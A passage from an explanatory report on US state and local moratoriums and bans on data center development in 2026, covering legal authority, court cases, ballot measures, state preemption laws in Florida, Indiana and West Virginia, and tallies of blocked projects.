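Industry lobbyists seem to worry more about the precedent than about New York. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb that developers now have to assume a pause could happen anywhere. The law firm Cuddy & Feder warned in *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development* (2026) that New York's bill would create "significant headwinds", partly because it would amend five bodies of state law.

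Developers can move projects out of a state that pauses data centers, and some were already taking them to Ohio, Indiana and other states in the spring. Texas would have been an obvious destination for projects leaving New York, but it announced its own pause less than three weeks after New York's. Developers gain less by moving as more states pause, though the remaining states may then get more projects than their grids can handle.

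Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause, which would stop developers from avoiding one state's pause by moving to another state. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects that a national pause would "hand AI over to China". That objection is much weaker against a pause in one state, since companies could still build in the other 49.

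Parts of the industry welcomed the Texas audit. Within a week, developers including Skybox Datacenters and Mara had committed to Abbott's standards, according to Patel (2026) in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. They stood to benefit because an audit that removes speculative requests leaves more room on the grid for developers who are ready to build. Critics doubted that it would slow growth much, and Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that the state had left out key details. Developers have less to gain from New York's pause, which the state may end by charging them more for the grid.

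## When can a city or county pause data centers?

A city or county can usually pause new data centers if its state has given it power over land use and it follows the state's rules for a temporary halt. By October 2026 nearly 500 local governments had adopted a pause or a ban. Cities generally have that power, but counties vary much more, and most Texas counties have almost none.

### What the ordinance does

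*Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), which the Office of the Attorney General of Texas wrote about a county that wanted to halt solar farms, points out that a moratorium suspends an approval developers already need. A rural county that requires no permit to build therefore has no approval to suspend.

The city council or county board passes an ordinance that opens with findings, its official reasons for the pause. A judge may later review these to decide whether the government had a legitimate purpose. In Hood County, Texas, the reasons in a draft order included protecting residents' health and safety and the risk that new projects could overburden roads, emergency services and the water supply (KERA News, 2026).

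The ordinance then lists the applications that staff must stop accepting or approving, such as rezonings, site plans and building permits. It may exempt small facilities. The pause in Groton, Connecticut, applied only to data centers larger than 5,000 square feet, so an ordinary office could still add a server room.

A moratorium also needs an end date, or at least an event that ends it. *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the issue and take part. Coweta County, Georgia, chose 180 days, and Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150.

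Planners are supposed to use a pause to write permanent rules. Groton's one-year pause led to a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. Other local governments end "by-right" approval, under which a developer who meets the written standards gets a permit without a vote. Bridges lists Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia among those that now require a special permit, with studies and a public hearing. That change also makes their largest projects subject to Virginia's new noise study.

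*Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, an alert to developers from the law firm WilmerHale, suggests that the rules adopted during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. That seems right for a company that can wait six months, because a setback requirement that makes its site unusable is a much bigger problem than the delay.

### What a local pause can't stop

A pause often can't stop a project whose developer has a vested right to finish it under the old rules. In some states, a developer acquires that right by filing a complete application, while others require a permit and substantial spending in reliance on it. Many ordinances, including Charlotte's, exempt projects already under way, which avoids the question of when the right vests.

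Chatham County, North Carolina, is in court over its yearlong moratorium on data centers. The developer ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million planning a 750 MW data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the site allowed one by right. The county adopted the moratorium afterward. If the court agrees that the permit created vested rights, the moratorium may not apply to the project that residents were most worried about, even if it stands for everyone else.

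Local governments also cannot control most electricity prices. A town that bars data centers can still pay part of the cost of one in the next county if the same utility serves both, as AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* points out.

Grid connections are also a separate process, so a developer can usually keep its place in the utility's queue while the county refuses to consider its site plan. But a local pause can interfere with the connection indirectly. When Hill County, Texas, adopted a pause, the developer RCM Hill complained that it threatened the company's ability to meet the state's standards for requesting a connection, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A developer that misses a grid operator's deadline might be delayed far longer than the county intended.

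### Where the power comes from

Local governments get their powers from the state in one of two main ways. Under home rule, a city or county has general lawmaking power and can act unless state law forbids it. Without home rule, it needs a statute that grants the specific power or necessarily implies it.

Texas cities can zone land, and a state statute lets them stop accepting permits during a temporary moratorium. San Marcos went further and banned data centers. Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* that land experts thought cities could have more success with zoning than counties had had with other methods. Counties have only the powers that state law gives them. Most can't zone, even though almost half of the data centers planned in Texas are outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

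Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, has more legal authority than most counties because a 1999 law known as Subchapter K lets it regulate some development to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. Residents argued that the law allowed the county to impose a six-month pause on data centers. One proposed project, Comanche Circle, would cover about 2,600 acres and draw up to five gigawatts, and residents feared it could use a million gallons of water a day.

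Hood County, Texas, commissioners considered a pause on data centers in early February 2026. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney disclosed a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt, who had asked the attorney general to investigate any county that tried one, The Texas Tribune reported. The commissioners voted the pause down, three to two. Later that month they rejected it again by the same margin and asked the attorney general whether they had the power to impose one. According to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026), Commissioner Kevin Andrews said the legal advice they had received was that they did not.

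The 2023 opinion on solar farms gives that advice some support. The attorney general's office found no statute authorizing a county moratorium on solar facilities and thought a court would probably strike one down. But it examined only the road and public health laws the county had cited, and expressly left other regulatory powers aside. It did not consider Subchapter K.

In May, Hill County took the legal risk that Hood County had avoided. Its commissioners voted three to two for a one-year pause, the first by a Texas county, although their attorney questioned whether it was legal. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the law was unsettled because there had not been "a good test case". He thought the county was on "good grounds" because the pause had an end date and the county had stated a need for study.

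RCM Hill sued in federal court on 27 May for $100 million, but the suit ended without a ruling on whether the county could pause data centers. The commissioners unanimously rescinded the pause in early June, and the company later dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Developers must now complete a checklist on water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. The county can use the checklist to learn about planned projects, but it still has no zoning power.

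The Logan County, Illinois, board approved a 12-month moratorium in May, but the local state's attorney then declared it invalid. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reported that this allowed the board to consider a $5 billion data center as early as August. St. Lawrence County, New York, passed a resolution urging its towns and other municipalities to consider a pause rather than adopting one itself, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

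### Six local cases

Five of the six governments below adopted a pause, and the sixth adopted a permanent ban.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | County wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
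| Seattle, Washington | By mid-July | One year | City is studying the effects of data centers |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | Developers had approached neighboring communities, but not the town |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | Local water supply is limited; no specific proposal |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Early September | Permanent | County acted before any developer applied |

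Most of these details come from Data Center Watch, whose September briefing describes a shift toward restrictions adopted before a developer arrives. *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing*, a trade newsletter, identifies Woodford County's ban as Kentucky's first permanent one (Urbano, 2026).

Acting early has a legal advantage. Harpersville had no applicant when it acted, so probably nobody there had a permit or money at stake, and a vested-rights claim like the one in Chatham County would be hard to bring. But officials who act early have less evidence to offer when a court asks what harm they were trying to prevent.

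Superior's pause can't affect the project that prompted it, because that project is in Minnesota, where the city has no authority. Superior residents could still face some of the traffic or the strain on shared infrastructure. The city can use the pause to decide its terms before a second developer looks for land on the Wisconsin side.

Independence County's pause will last more than five years, over ten times as long as Harpersville's. A water shortage may well take that long to fix if it requires a new reservoir or pipeline. But the longer a pause lasts, the more it looks like a ban, and a landowner may claim that the county has in effect taken the property and owes compensation. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building halt around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of pauses longer than a year. Santa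 Fe County's 18-month pause is also longer than a year, but the county has a defined task to complete in that time.

A permanent ban changes the zoning rules, so it doesn't depend on a study or a deadline, though a later board can repeal it. A place can also replace a temporary ban with a permanent one, as St. Charles, Missouri, did. The city adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). A year later, the National League of Cities listed the city as having a permanent ban.

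Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" and suggests that officials and developers could address many concerns before a pause is needed, through openness, consultation and conservation measures. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer, along with hiring and wage targets. A city with lawyers and several interested developers can do that, but a town like Harpersville may need a six-month pause to find out what to ask for.

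### How many places have paused data centers

KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (7 October 2026) has the latest dated count of towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or a ban.

Two counts from August were higher. Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, reported that The Information, a technology news site, had counted more than 500 jurisdictions and that Heatmap, a climate news site, had counted over 530 local laws in 42 states. Both August counts were broader, so the lower October figure doesn't mean that communities were changing their minds. They included places that restrict data centers, which can mean a zoning limit without a pause. Heatmap also counted laws rather than places, so a town that adopted a pause and later a ban would count twice.

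Other August figures were far lower. The National League of Cities counted 76 local governments that had at least attempted a pause or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That list was plainly incomplete, because Georgia Tech researchers had found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. McGuireWoods told clients that "more than 100" local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, which was true but a large understatement if Heatmap was right.

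Some counts mix adopted measures with proposals, as the count of 30 legislatures does. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans "passed or proposed" in California since June. Resolutions don't necessarily block data centers. Jefferson, Texas, unanimously adopted one opposing them in August, but developers could still apply there. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported in its headline that 69 jurisdictions were blocking construction, but the tracker it relied on listed 50 active bans and four permanent ones. The other 15 were proposed, under consideration or expired.

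These counts will become less reliable as more pauses expire. A six-month pause adopted in March 2026 ended in September unless officials extended it, but a running total may still include it. The number of pauses in force on a given day is therefore probably below 500, though nobody seems to publish that figure.

The speed of the increase is clearer. At the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported a total of over 300 since 2023, most of them from 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and South. The Information counted more than 150 new local bans in July. The two figures come from different trackers, but together they make a total near 500 quite believable. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by early August most states had at least one local pause, and that most pauses were meant to give local governments time to write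 standards.

### What the courts have decided

Few of these pauses have produced a court ruling. The clearest loss for a local government came in Imperial County, California, where a developer wants to build what would be the state's largest data center. The county had used an emergency ordinance, which California allows only for a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer argued that public opposition wasn't such a threat.

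In September the court struck down the pause because the county hadn't provided enough evidence of such a threat (Dodd 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county said it was drafting a new pause to address the court's concerns. The developer still didn't have permission to build, because the project needed an environmental review.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit over a moratorium, partly because the company was inconsistent about what property right it claimed to have lost. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can sue again.

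Another Tennessee case challenges a ban in Hawkins County. The Beacon Center, which represents the company ExoticRidge, argues that the county had no evidence of public harm and left more damaging industries alone. It also argues that the ban amounted to zoning and that the county didn't follow the procedures the state requires for zoning. The procedural claim looks more promising to me, because courts usually give local governments a lot of room to decide which land uses are harmful. Developers in several states are making similar constitutional arguments in federal court, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

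The developer in the Chatham County case also made a procedural claim, accusing the county of violating North Carolina's law on development moratoriums (Dixon, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*, April 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

Developers sued Hood County, which had never adopted a pause, claiming that it had missed legal deadlines for reviewing two projects and that the plans were therefore automatically approved. A judge dismissed the suit in July, allowing the county to continue its reviews (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The developers appealed. The ruling set no broad precedent on county power, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*. Even so, a county that can't declare a pause may be able to take its time reviewing an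 application if it meets the deadlines.

The results so far suggest that a pause is most at risk when a county lacks clear authority or uses an emergency procedure without evidence of an emergency. A pause should be much safer if a city with zoning power holds a hearing, exempts projects that already have permits and sets an end date. But the cost of a lawsuit can settle the matter before a judge rules, as it probably did in Hill County.

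### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, voters chose the side favoring limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to the Ballotpedia analysis *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

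| What voters approved | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as on large data centers only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 |
| Zoning for areas that had none, in Adams County, Ohio | 2 |
| A public vote before certain projects can proceed | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |

Only three of the 27 measures were moratoriums, so most voters who acted chose something more lasting than a pause. Some measures require a public vote, and the one in Grove City, Ohio, applies to developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The two Adams County measures gave rural areas the zoning power that most Texas counties lack.

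Seven of the 13 defeated measures were non-binding statements of support. Four others would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industrial use. Of the remaining two, one would have allowed data centers on a tract in Boulder City, Nevada, and the other would have upheld an Ohio village's negotiating terms with a developer.

The 41 contests took place in ten states, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), but 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. The 40 wins are therefore weak evidence about the average American town, although a Gallup poll that year did find 71% of Americans opposed to a data center in their area. Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in 2026. Clarksville, Arkansas, had two more measures scheduled for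 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, had one.

Residents can't always force a vote. In June, a Maryland judge ruled that Frederick County's voters could not decide on a data center zone because, under the county's charter, an ordinance isn't a law that can go to a referendum (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). Opponents there have to persuade the county council or replace its members.

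## Do state rules override or support local moratoriums?

Most state data center laws leave local moratoriums alone. West Virginia is the clear exception: it bars counties and cities from enforcing a pause against a large data center that the state has certified. Florida passed a law in 2026 to preserve local zoning power, but an older state law may forbid the kind of pause that many Florida counties have since adopted.

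### How a state law overrides a local one

State law generally overrides a conflicting local ordinance. Lawyers call this preemption, and it can be express or implied.

Preemption is express when a state law explicitly bars local governments from regulating something. Even then, lawyers can disagree about what the wording means. The Florida Attorney General (2026) concluded that a state law expressly bars towns from fining the owners of stray shopping carts. In 2007, the same office had found no express preemption in that law.

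Preemption is implied when a court infers it from what the state law does. The court may find that the state has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for local rules, or that a local rule makes the state law impossible to carry out. Suppose a state guaranteed developers a decision on every data center application within 90 days. A county's one-year pause would conflict with that guarantee even if the law never mentioned pauses.

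A state standard can also either set a minimum that towns may make stricter or impose a uniform rule that overrides local limits. Suppose a state limits data center noise to 55 decibels at the nearest home. Under a minimum standard, a town could lower the limit to 50. Under a uniform rule, the town's limit would be void, and a data center that produces 53 decibels at the nearest home would meet the noise limit everywhere in the state.

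A moratorium allows no new data centers, so it is stricter than any noise limit, and a state minimum standard would not override it. A uniform state noise rule would put a moratorium adopted because of noise at risk of being overridden, but might not affect one adopted because of a water shortage.

### Florida: powers "granted by law"

Florida's SB 484 provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to use the planning and land development powers "granted by law with respect to large load customers", which are customers with an expected peak of at least 50 MW, according to the enrolled text, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026). The House passed the bill by 92 votes to 16 and the Senate by 31 to 6, and Governor Ron DeSantis approved it on 7 May 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026). The section on local power took effect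 immediately.

DeSantis said SB 484 ensures that local governments keep "the authority to reject data center development" (Costeines, 2026, *DeSantis Signs Legislation Regulating AI Data Centers, Protections for Ratepayers*). The statute preserves whatever powers local governments have under other laws, but it doesn't mention rejecting a data center or setting stricter standards than the state's. Those existing powers normally include refusing a rezoning, so DeSantis's description is roughly right, but a county that wants to refuse a project has to rely on Florida's general planning law. FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* adds that SB 484 creates no statewide siting approval that could replace local permission.

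SB 484 does strengthen local decisions in one way. The state may not issue a water permit for a large data center if local zoning and the local comprehensive plan prohibit the proposed use.

SB 180, which the Florida legislature passed in 2025 to speed up hurricane recovery, constrains the state's counties. Busch (2026), in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*, explains that it bars "more restrictive or burdensome" changes to local plans, land regulations and review procedures until October 2027. It applies to counties named in the federal disaster declarations for three 2024 hurricanes, which together covered every county in the state. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, a group that wants the law changed, but the state has been enforcing it, with its commerce department sending letters that declare local plan amendments void.

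It is unclear whether SB 180 covers a pause on data centers. Its ban on moratoriums in those counties concerns property the hurricanes damaged, according to the wording reprinted in a later bill (Florida Senate, 2026). A pause that affects only undamaged farmland would seem to fall outside that ban. But a developer could argue that any pause is a more restrictive regulation or procedure, which SB 180 forbids regardless of damage.

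If SB 180 does cover such a pause, a court would have to decide which law prevails. Counties can argue that SB 484 is newer and deals specifically with large loads, and courts often prefer the later and more specific law. SB 484 also states that local plans and regulations should address the problems these customers cause, which is hard if a county can't adopt new rules. Developers can answer that SB 484 protects only powers "granted by law", and that SB 180 took some of those powers away.

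SB 840 would have settled the question by ending the statewide restriction in July 2026 and limiting future ones to rebuilding after hurricanes. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the House never gave it a hearing. The bill's failure helps the developers a little, though courts rarely give a failed bill much weight.

Local officials are also unsure whether state rules override moratoriums. When DeSantis signed SB 484, Pinellas County was waiting for legal opinions on whether the bill overrode SB 180, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. In August, Volusia County's council held a hearing on a six-month pause, then told its staff to prepare a complete ban. The Daytona Chamber's *County Council Update* (2026) noted that the ban would affect a single 40-acre parcel and that its legality "remains unclear".

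### Indiana: an agreement before the tax break

Indiana's HB 1210 (2026) requires certain data center users to "enter into an agreement with local officials" before they can use a state certificate that exempts their purchases from sales tax, according to the bill's official digest, which PolicyRisk reproduces. Under the agreement, the data center contributes up to 1% of its tax savings to the municipality, according to *Developer Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Faegre Drinker.

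Representative Ed Soliday, who sponsored the original exemption in 2019, gave the example of a data center planned for Hammond, News From The States reported. The data center might spend $5 billion on equipment every five years. At Indiana's 7% sales tax rate, the exemption would save the company $350 million, and 1% of that is $3.5 million for the local government.

Local officials have more bargaining power than the payment suggests, because they can collect at most $3.5 million, while a company that fails to reach an agreement stands to lose $350 million. But this does not amount to requiring local consent to the data center itself. A developer who gives up the tax break can build without the agreement, and one who signs it still needs zoning approval. A county moratorium therefore seems to work as it did before HB 1210.

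Indiana legislators also considered a bill, HB 1333, that would have preempted local land-use rules for data centers on farmland with certain types of poor soil. It would probably have overridden a county's moratorium on that land. The bill came closer than any other 2026 bill discussed here to barring local moratoriums, but it stalled in a Senate committee. A 2025 Indiana law had already overridden local control of some private power plants of the kind data centers favor, so a county may be able to pause a data center but not the power plant beside it.

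Pennsylvania's executive order supports local pauses much more strongly than HB 1210 does. While a township refuses to consider a zoning application, the developer can't get the local approval it needs for a state environmental permit.

### West Virginia: "the whole field"

West Virginia's HB 2014 (2025) expressly preempts local regulation of high-impact data centers and microgrid districts that the state has certified. The codified text, the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, declares an intent to "occupy the whole field" of regulating them. Counties and cities, including home-rule cities, may not adopt or enforce rules that limit such projects "in any way". The act exempts the projects from local zoning, noise, lighting and land-use rules, and from local building permits and inspections.

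A moratorium is a local rule that limits construction, so it can't stop a certified project. West Virginia's guide for developers, *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), also treats local limits on construction and expansion as preempted.

A certified data center must still pay local property taxes at the usual rates, along with fees for services such as fire protection and ambulances. It must also follow the State Building Code.

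The override depends on certification. *West Virginia Code §11-6N-2* sets the threshold at a "critical IT load", meaning the power used by the computing equipment, of 90 MW. A 40 MW data center outside a certified microgrid district would still have to obey a county pause. West Virginia counties therefore cannot block the largest projects, which usually worry neighbors most.

The enrolled text of the West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 4983* (2026) mostly authorizes the commerce department's rule on how to certify projects. It contains nothing about local ordinances, so the power to override them comes entirely from the 2025 act.

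Two Republican delegates, Henry Dillon and Chris Anders, tried to amend HB 4983 to give local people a say (Coyne, 2026, *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*). Their amendment would have required a buffer of at least 500 feet between a data center and any home, school or church. It would also have required the county to hold an election on whether to reject a project if 10% of the people living within ten miles signed a petition. The House rejected the amendment 87 to 6.

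A milder Democratic amendment, which would only have required developers to disclose their water source and expected use, lost 70 to 23. A separate bill to restore local control, HB 5620, went to committee on 16 February, and BillTrack50's *WV HB5620* (2026) records no further progress.

### Laws that don't mention land use

Alabama's SB 270, Idaho's HB 911, South Dakota's SB 135 and Tennessee's HB 1847 concern what data centers pay for electricity. They regulate a data center's dealings with its utility and don't give the data center a right to build anywhere. A local pause doesn't conflict with these laws, because the utility can offer the required terms whenever the data center is allowed to open. A court would therefore have little reason to find implied preemption.

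In states with laws like these, whether a pause is valid depends on older rules about local powers and procedures, which can still invalidate it. The court that struck down Imperial County's pause applied California's test for emergency moratoriums, as Dodd reported, and didn't need a state data center law.

No court appears to have struck down a local pause because it conflicted with a state data center law. Florida, where counties have adopted many pauses under two conflicting laws, is probably the most likely place for such a ruling.

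### One project in three states

Suppose a developer wants to build a 150 MW data center on unincorporated land. It has no permits yet, and the county has just adopted a one-year moratorium. The state law decides whether the pause holds:

| State | Does the county's pause hold? | Who can stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Probably, unless a court decides that SB 180 forbids it | The county; also the state, by refusing a water permit |
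| West Virginia | No, once the state certifies the project | State agencies, if it fails to qualify or can't get a permit it needs |
| A state whose law covers only power prices | Yes, if the county has power over land use and follows the proper procedure | The county |

The Florida project is three times the size at which SB 484 starts to protect local authority. If a court threw out the pause, the county might still be able to stop the project. SB 180 restricts new rules, but it doesn't seem to prevent a county from applying existing ones. If the land is zoned for farming, the commissioners could refuse to rezone it. Their position would be much weaker if the zoning already allowed data centers.

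In West Virginia, the developer would first check the project against the 90 MW threshold. If the computing equipment uses 115 MW and cooling and other systems use the remaining 35 MW, the project qualifies. The developer then applies for certification, which the state can grant at any stage of development. A 14-day review begins once the application is complete, according to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *High-Impact Data Center Certification Preparation*. Certification could therefore make the county's one-year pause ineffective within weeks.

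Under the 2026 rules, a developer must flag any significant and unreasonable burden on nearby property owners and explain how it will offset the harm. The state commerce department can check or challenge those claims. The project must also follow state and federal environmental laws. The county commissioners can object to the project but cannot vote on it.

In the third state, the utility commission might require a long contract and a large deposit, which could make the project too expensive, but the commission has no authority over the county's pause. If the county had no zoning power, like most Texas counties, the pause would probably fail and nobody local could stop the project.

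### When a state pause and a local pause overlap

New York's pause covers state environmental permits, a town's pause covers local approvals, and neither ends the other. A developer that needs both permits and approvals has to wait until both pauses are over.

Lysander's six-month halt, adopted in May, was due to expire in November. Unless the town extended it, local officials can consider the 300 MW project there again, but the state still can't work on any discretionary permit it needs. A 30 MW data center is too small for the state order, so it would face no moratorium once a town's pause ended.

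The state pause could also end first. For example, New York might resume reviews on 1 July 2027 while a town's pause lasts until 1 November. If the state needs eight months to decide and the town needs four, both finish on 1 March 2028, and the town's pause doesn't delay the project. If the town also needs eight months, the project has to wait until July 2028.

That assumes the state and local reviews can run at the same time. In New York, a state permit application is incomplete without an environmental review, which the town often leads. If the town's moratorium stops that review, the state may not be able to start its own.

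The overlap could last longer if Governor Hochul signs the legislature's moratorium bill. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported in early December that the bill was on its way to her desk and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it. A one-year pause that began in late December 2026 would run until late 2027, even if the state finished its study and lifted the current order in the summer.

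In Texas, the end of the state pause will matter more to most rural residents because few counties have their own. When grid approvals resume, a project in San Marcos will still face the city's ban, while one in Hill County will face only the checklist that replaced the county's moratorium, as Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. Other Texas counties may hesitate to try a pause when the state's ends. Arauz Peña (2026) found in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* that developers' legal challenges were making this difficult.

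### Local control or one rule for the whole state?

The case for a single state rule is that data centers benefit people outside the host county. West Virginia's act lists jobs and public revenue among its purposes and promises "uniform and consistent application". A developer who must satisfy one state agency also faces less risk than one who could lose a county vote after spending millions on a site.

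Delegate Jonathan Pinson, a West Virginia Republican, argued that the Dillon-Anders amendment would "prohibit the industry altogether". That seems exaggerated for a 500-foot buffer, which a developer with a large rural site could probably provide. His objection to the petition was stronger, because a developer could meet every written standard and still lose an election in which people up to 15 miles away could vote.

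West Virginia's law removes local limits on noise and lighting without replacing them with state limits. Neighbors instead get a case-by-case review of burdens, which begins with the developer's own account of them. The law is therefore less uniform than a statewide noise limit would be, and two certified data centers could end up with quite different conditions.

The law also worries people who want development. Morganne Tenney, whose job is to attract employers, runs the development authority in Putnam County, West Virginia. She told MetroNews that her concerns about HB 2014 "remain intact even after the bill passed" (*Local officials still question property tax split, zoning restrictions*, 2025). Delegate Laura Kimble, a Republican who said she wasn't against data centers, voted against both the 2025 act and the 2026 rules because they took decisions away from local people. Allen, Bastress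 and O'Leary (2025) argue in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools* that the act has broad consequences for school districts as well as local governments.

Residents of Tucker County, which depends on outdoor tourism, want to know why their local governments can't regulate a proposed data center and gas plant. Some people in Mingo County often go days without running water and fear that a data center would get new supplies before they do. A state agency could deal with either problem, but it has less reason to notice them than a county commission whose members live nearby.

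Local control has its own weaknesses. A refusal may just send the data center to the next county. A local government can also approve a project without planning for it properly. Fort Meade, Florida, approved a hyperscale data center, and in April 2026 the state's commerce secretary wrote to the mayor that its planning was "fundamentally flawed".

A sensible division would have the state handle electricity costs and shared water supplies, which cross county lines, and local governments decide on land use and noise, perhaps above a state minimum. Florida's law comes fairly close to that, at least if SB 180 doesn't interfere. *Florida Puts New Guardrails Around Data Centers* (2026), a post on Conduit Street, the blog of Maryland's association of counties, recommends the law as a possible model. Counties have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but the case for this division doesn't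 depend on that interest.

Other states may also have less reason to copy West Virginia than they did in 2025. About 11% of the newer data center bills that Bernard reviewed would create or increase incentives, compared with about 32% in an earlier set. A state that is trying less hard to attract data centers has less to gain from overriding counties that don't want them.

### Have state standards led towns to lift their pauses?

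There is no clear case of a town or county lifting its moratorium because the state had adopted standards. Hill County dropped its moratorium after a developer sued. A legal opinion ended Logan County's, and a court ruling ended Imperial County's.

In Florida, the state law seems to have encouraged more pauses. Less than seven weeks after DeSantis signed SB 484, Clay, Hernando and Lake counties advanced 12-month moratoriums on the same day, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026). Arradondo (2026) reported in *Florida data center freeze* that Pasco County enacted a one-year pause on 14 July.

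Several local measures rely on SB 484. Walton County cites it as specific authority for an outright ban on data centers, and a draft county moratorium posted by the watershed group WWALS (2026) quotes its section on local governments' powers. Some of these counties might have acted anyway, since local opposition was growing across the country, but their lawyers evidently saw the law as permission.

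The national figures are consistent with this. Local pauses and bans multiplied over the summer, just as many of the year's state laws were taking effect. The number might have risen even faster without those laws, so the increase doesn't prove that they failed to slow it.

State rules haven't replaced local moratoriums, partly because they mostly deal with other problems. A law that makes a data center pay for its substation doesn't set how far the building must be from a school. Local officials are looking elsewhere for guidance on such questions. In May, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published recommendations for its communities, including tips on spotting a data center application that describes the project only as "light industrial", according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026).

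It is also early to expect many pauses to end. The Clay County (2026) ordinance lasts 12 months or until the county's own new rules take effect, whichever comes first. County staff must study what other places in Florida and around the country have done before recommending those rules. New state standards might make that work easier but wouldn't end the pause.

Florida should provide a better test in summer 2027. SB 484 requires an independent study of large data centers, with recommendations on siting, by 1 July. Pasco County's pause is due to end about two weeks later, leaving the county very little time to use the findings. If SB 180 does apply to data centers, Pasco also couldn't adopt stricter permanent rules until October, so developers would have more than two months to apply under the old ones.

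## Have the rules changed what gets built?

There is little sign so far that state rules have reduced data center construction nationwide. Spending on data center buildings nearly doubled in the year to October 2026. Some projects have stopped, moved or shrunk, but in the best-documented cases the cause was a local refusal or a missing tax break. Most of the 2026 laws are also too new to show up in construction figures, because a large data center often spends more than a year in planning before work begins.

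### What the project figures count

Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 data center projects worth $68 billion between April and June 2026, TechSpot reported, citing Data Center Watch. In the first quarter, Data Center Watch had counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, the most in any quarter up to then.

Data Center Watch counts the full value of both "blocked" projects, which officials refused or developers withdrew, and "delayed" ones, which are only behind schedule. A short delay therefore adds as much to the total as a cancellation. Its first report counted all $79 million of GI Partners' data center in Santa Clara, California, as "delayed" because the project lost five months to a local permit denial that the city council later reversed.

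That $79 million appears to be what GI Partners paid for the property, not what the data center would cost. The values come from public sources and don't all measure the same thing. Three of the 16 projects in the first report had no disclosed value, so they added nothing to its total. Data Center Watch gave both $152 billion and $156 billion for 2025 on the same page. The totals also depend heavily on a few very large projects. The second quarter of 2025 had only 20 projects but came to $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*.

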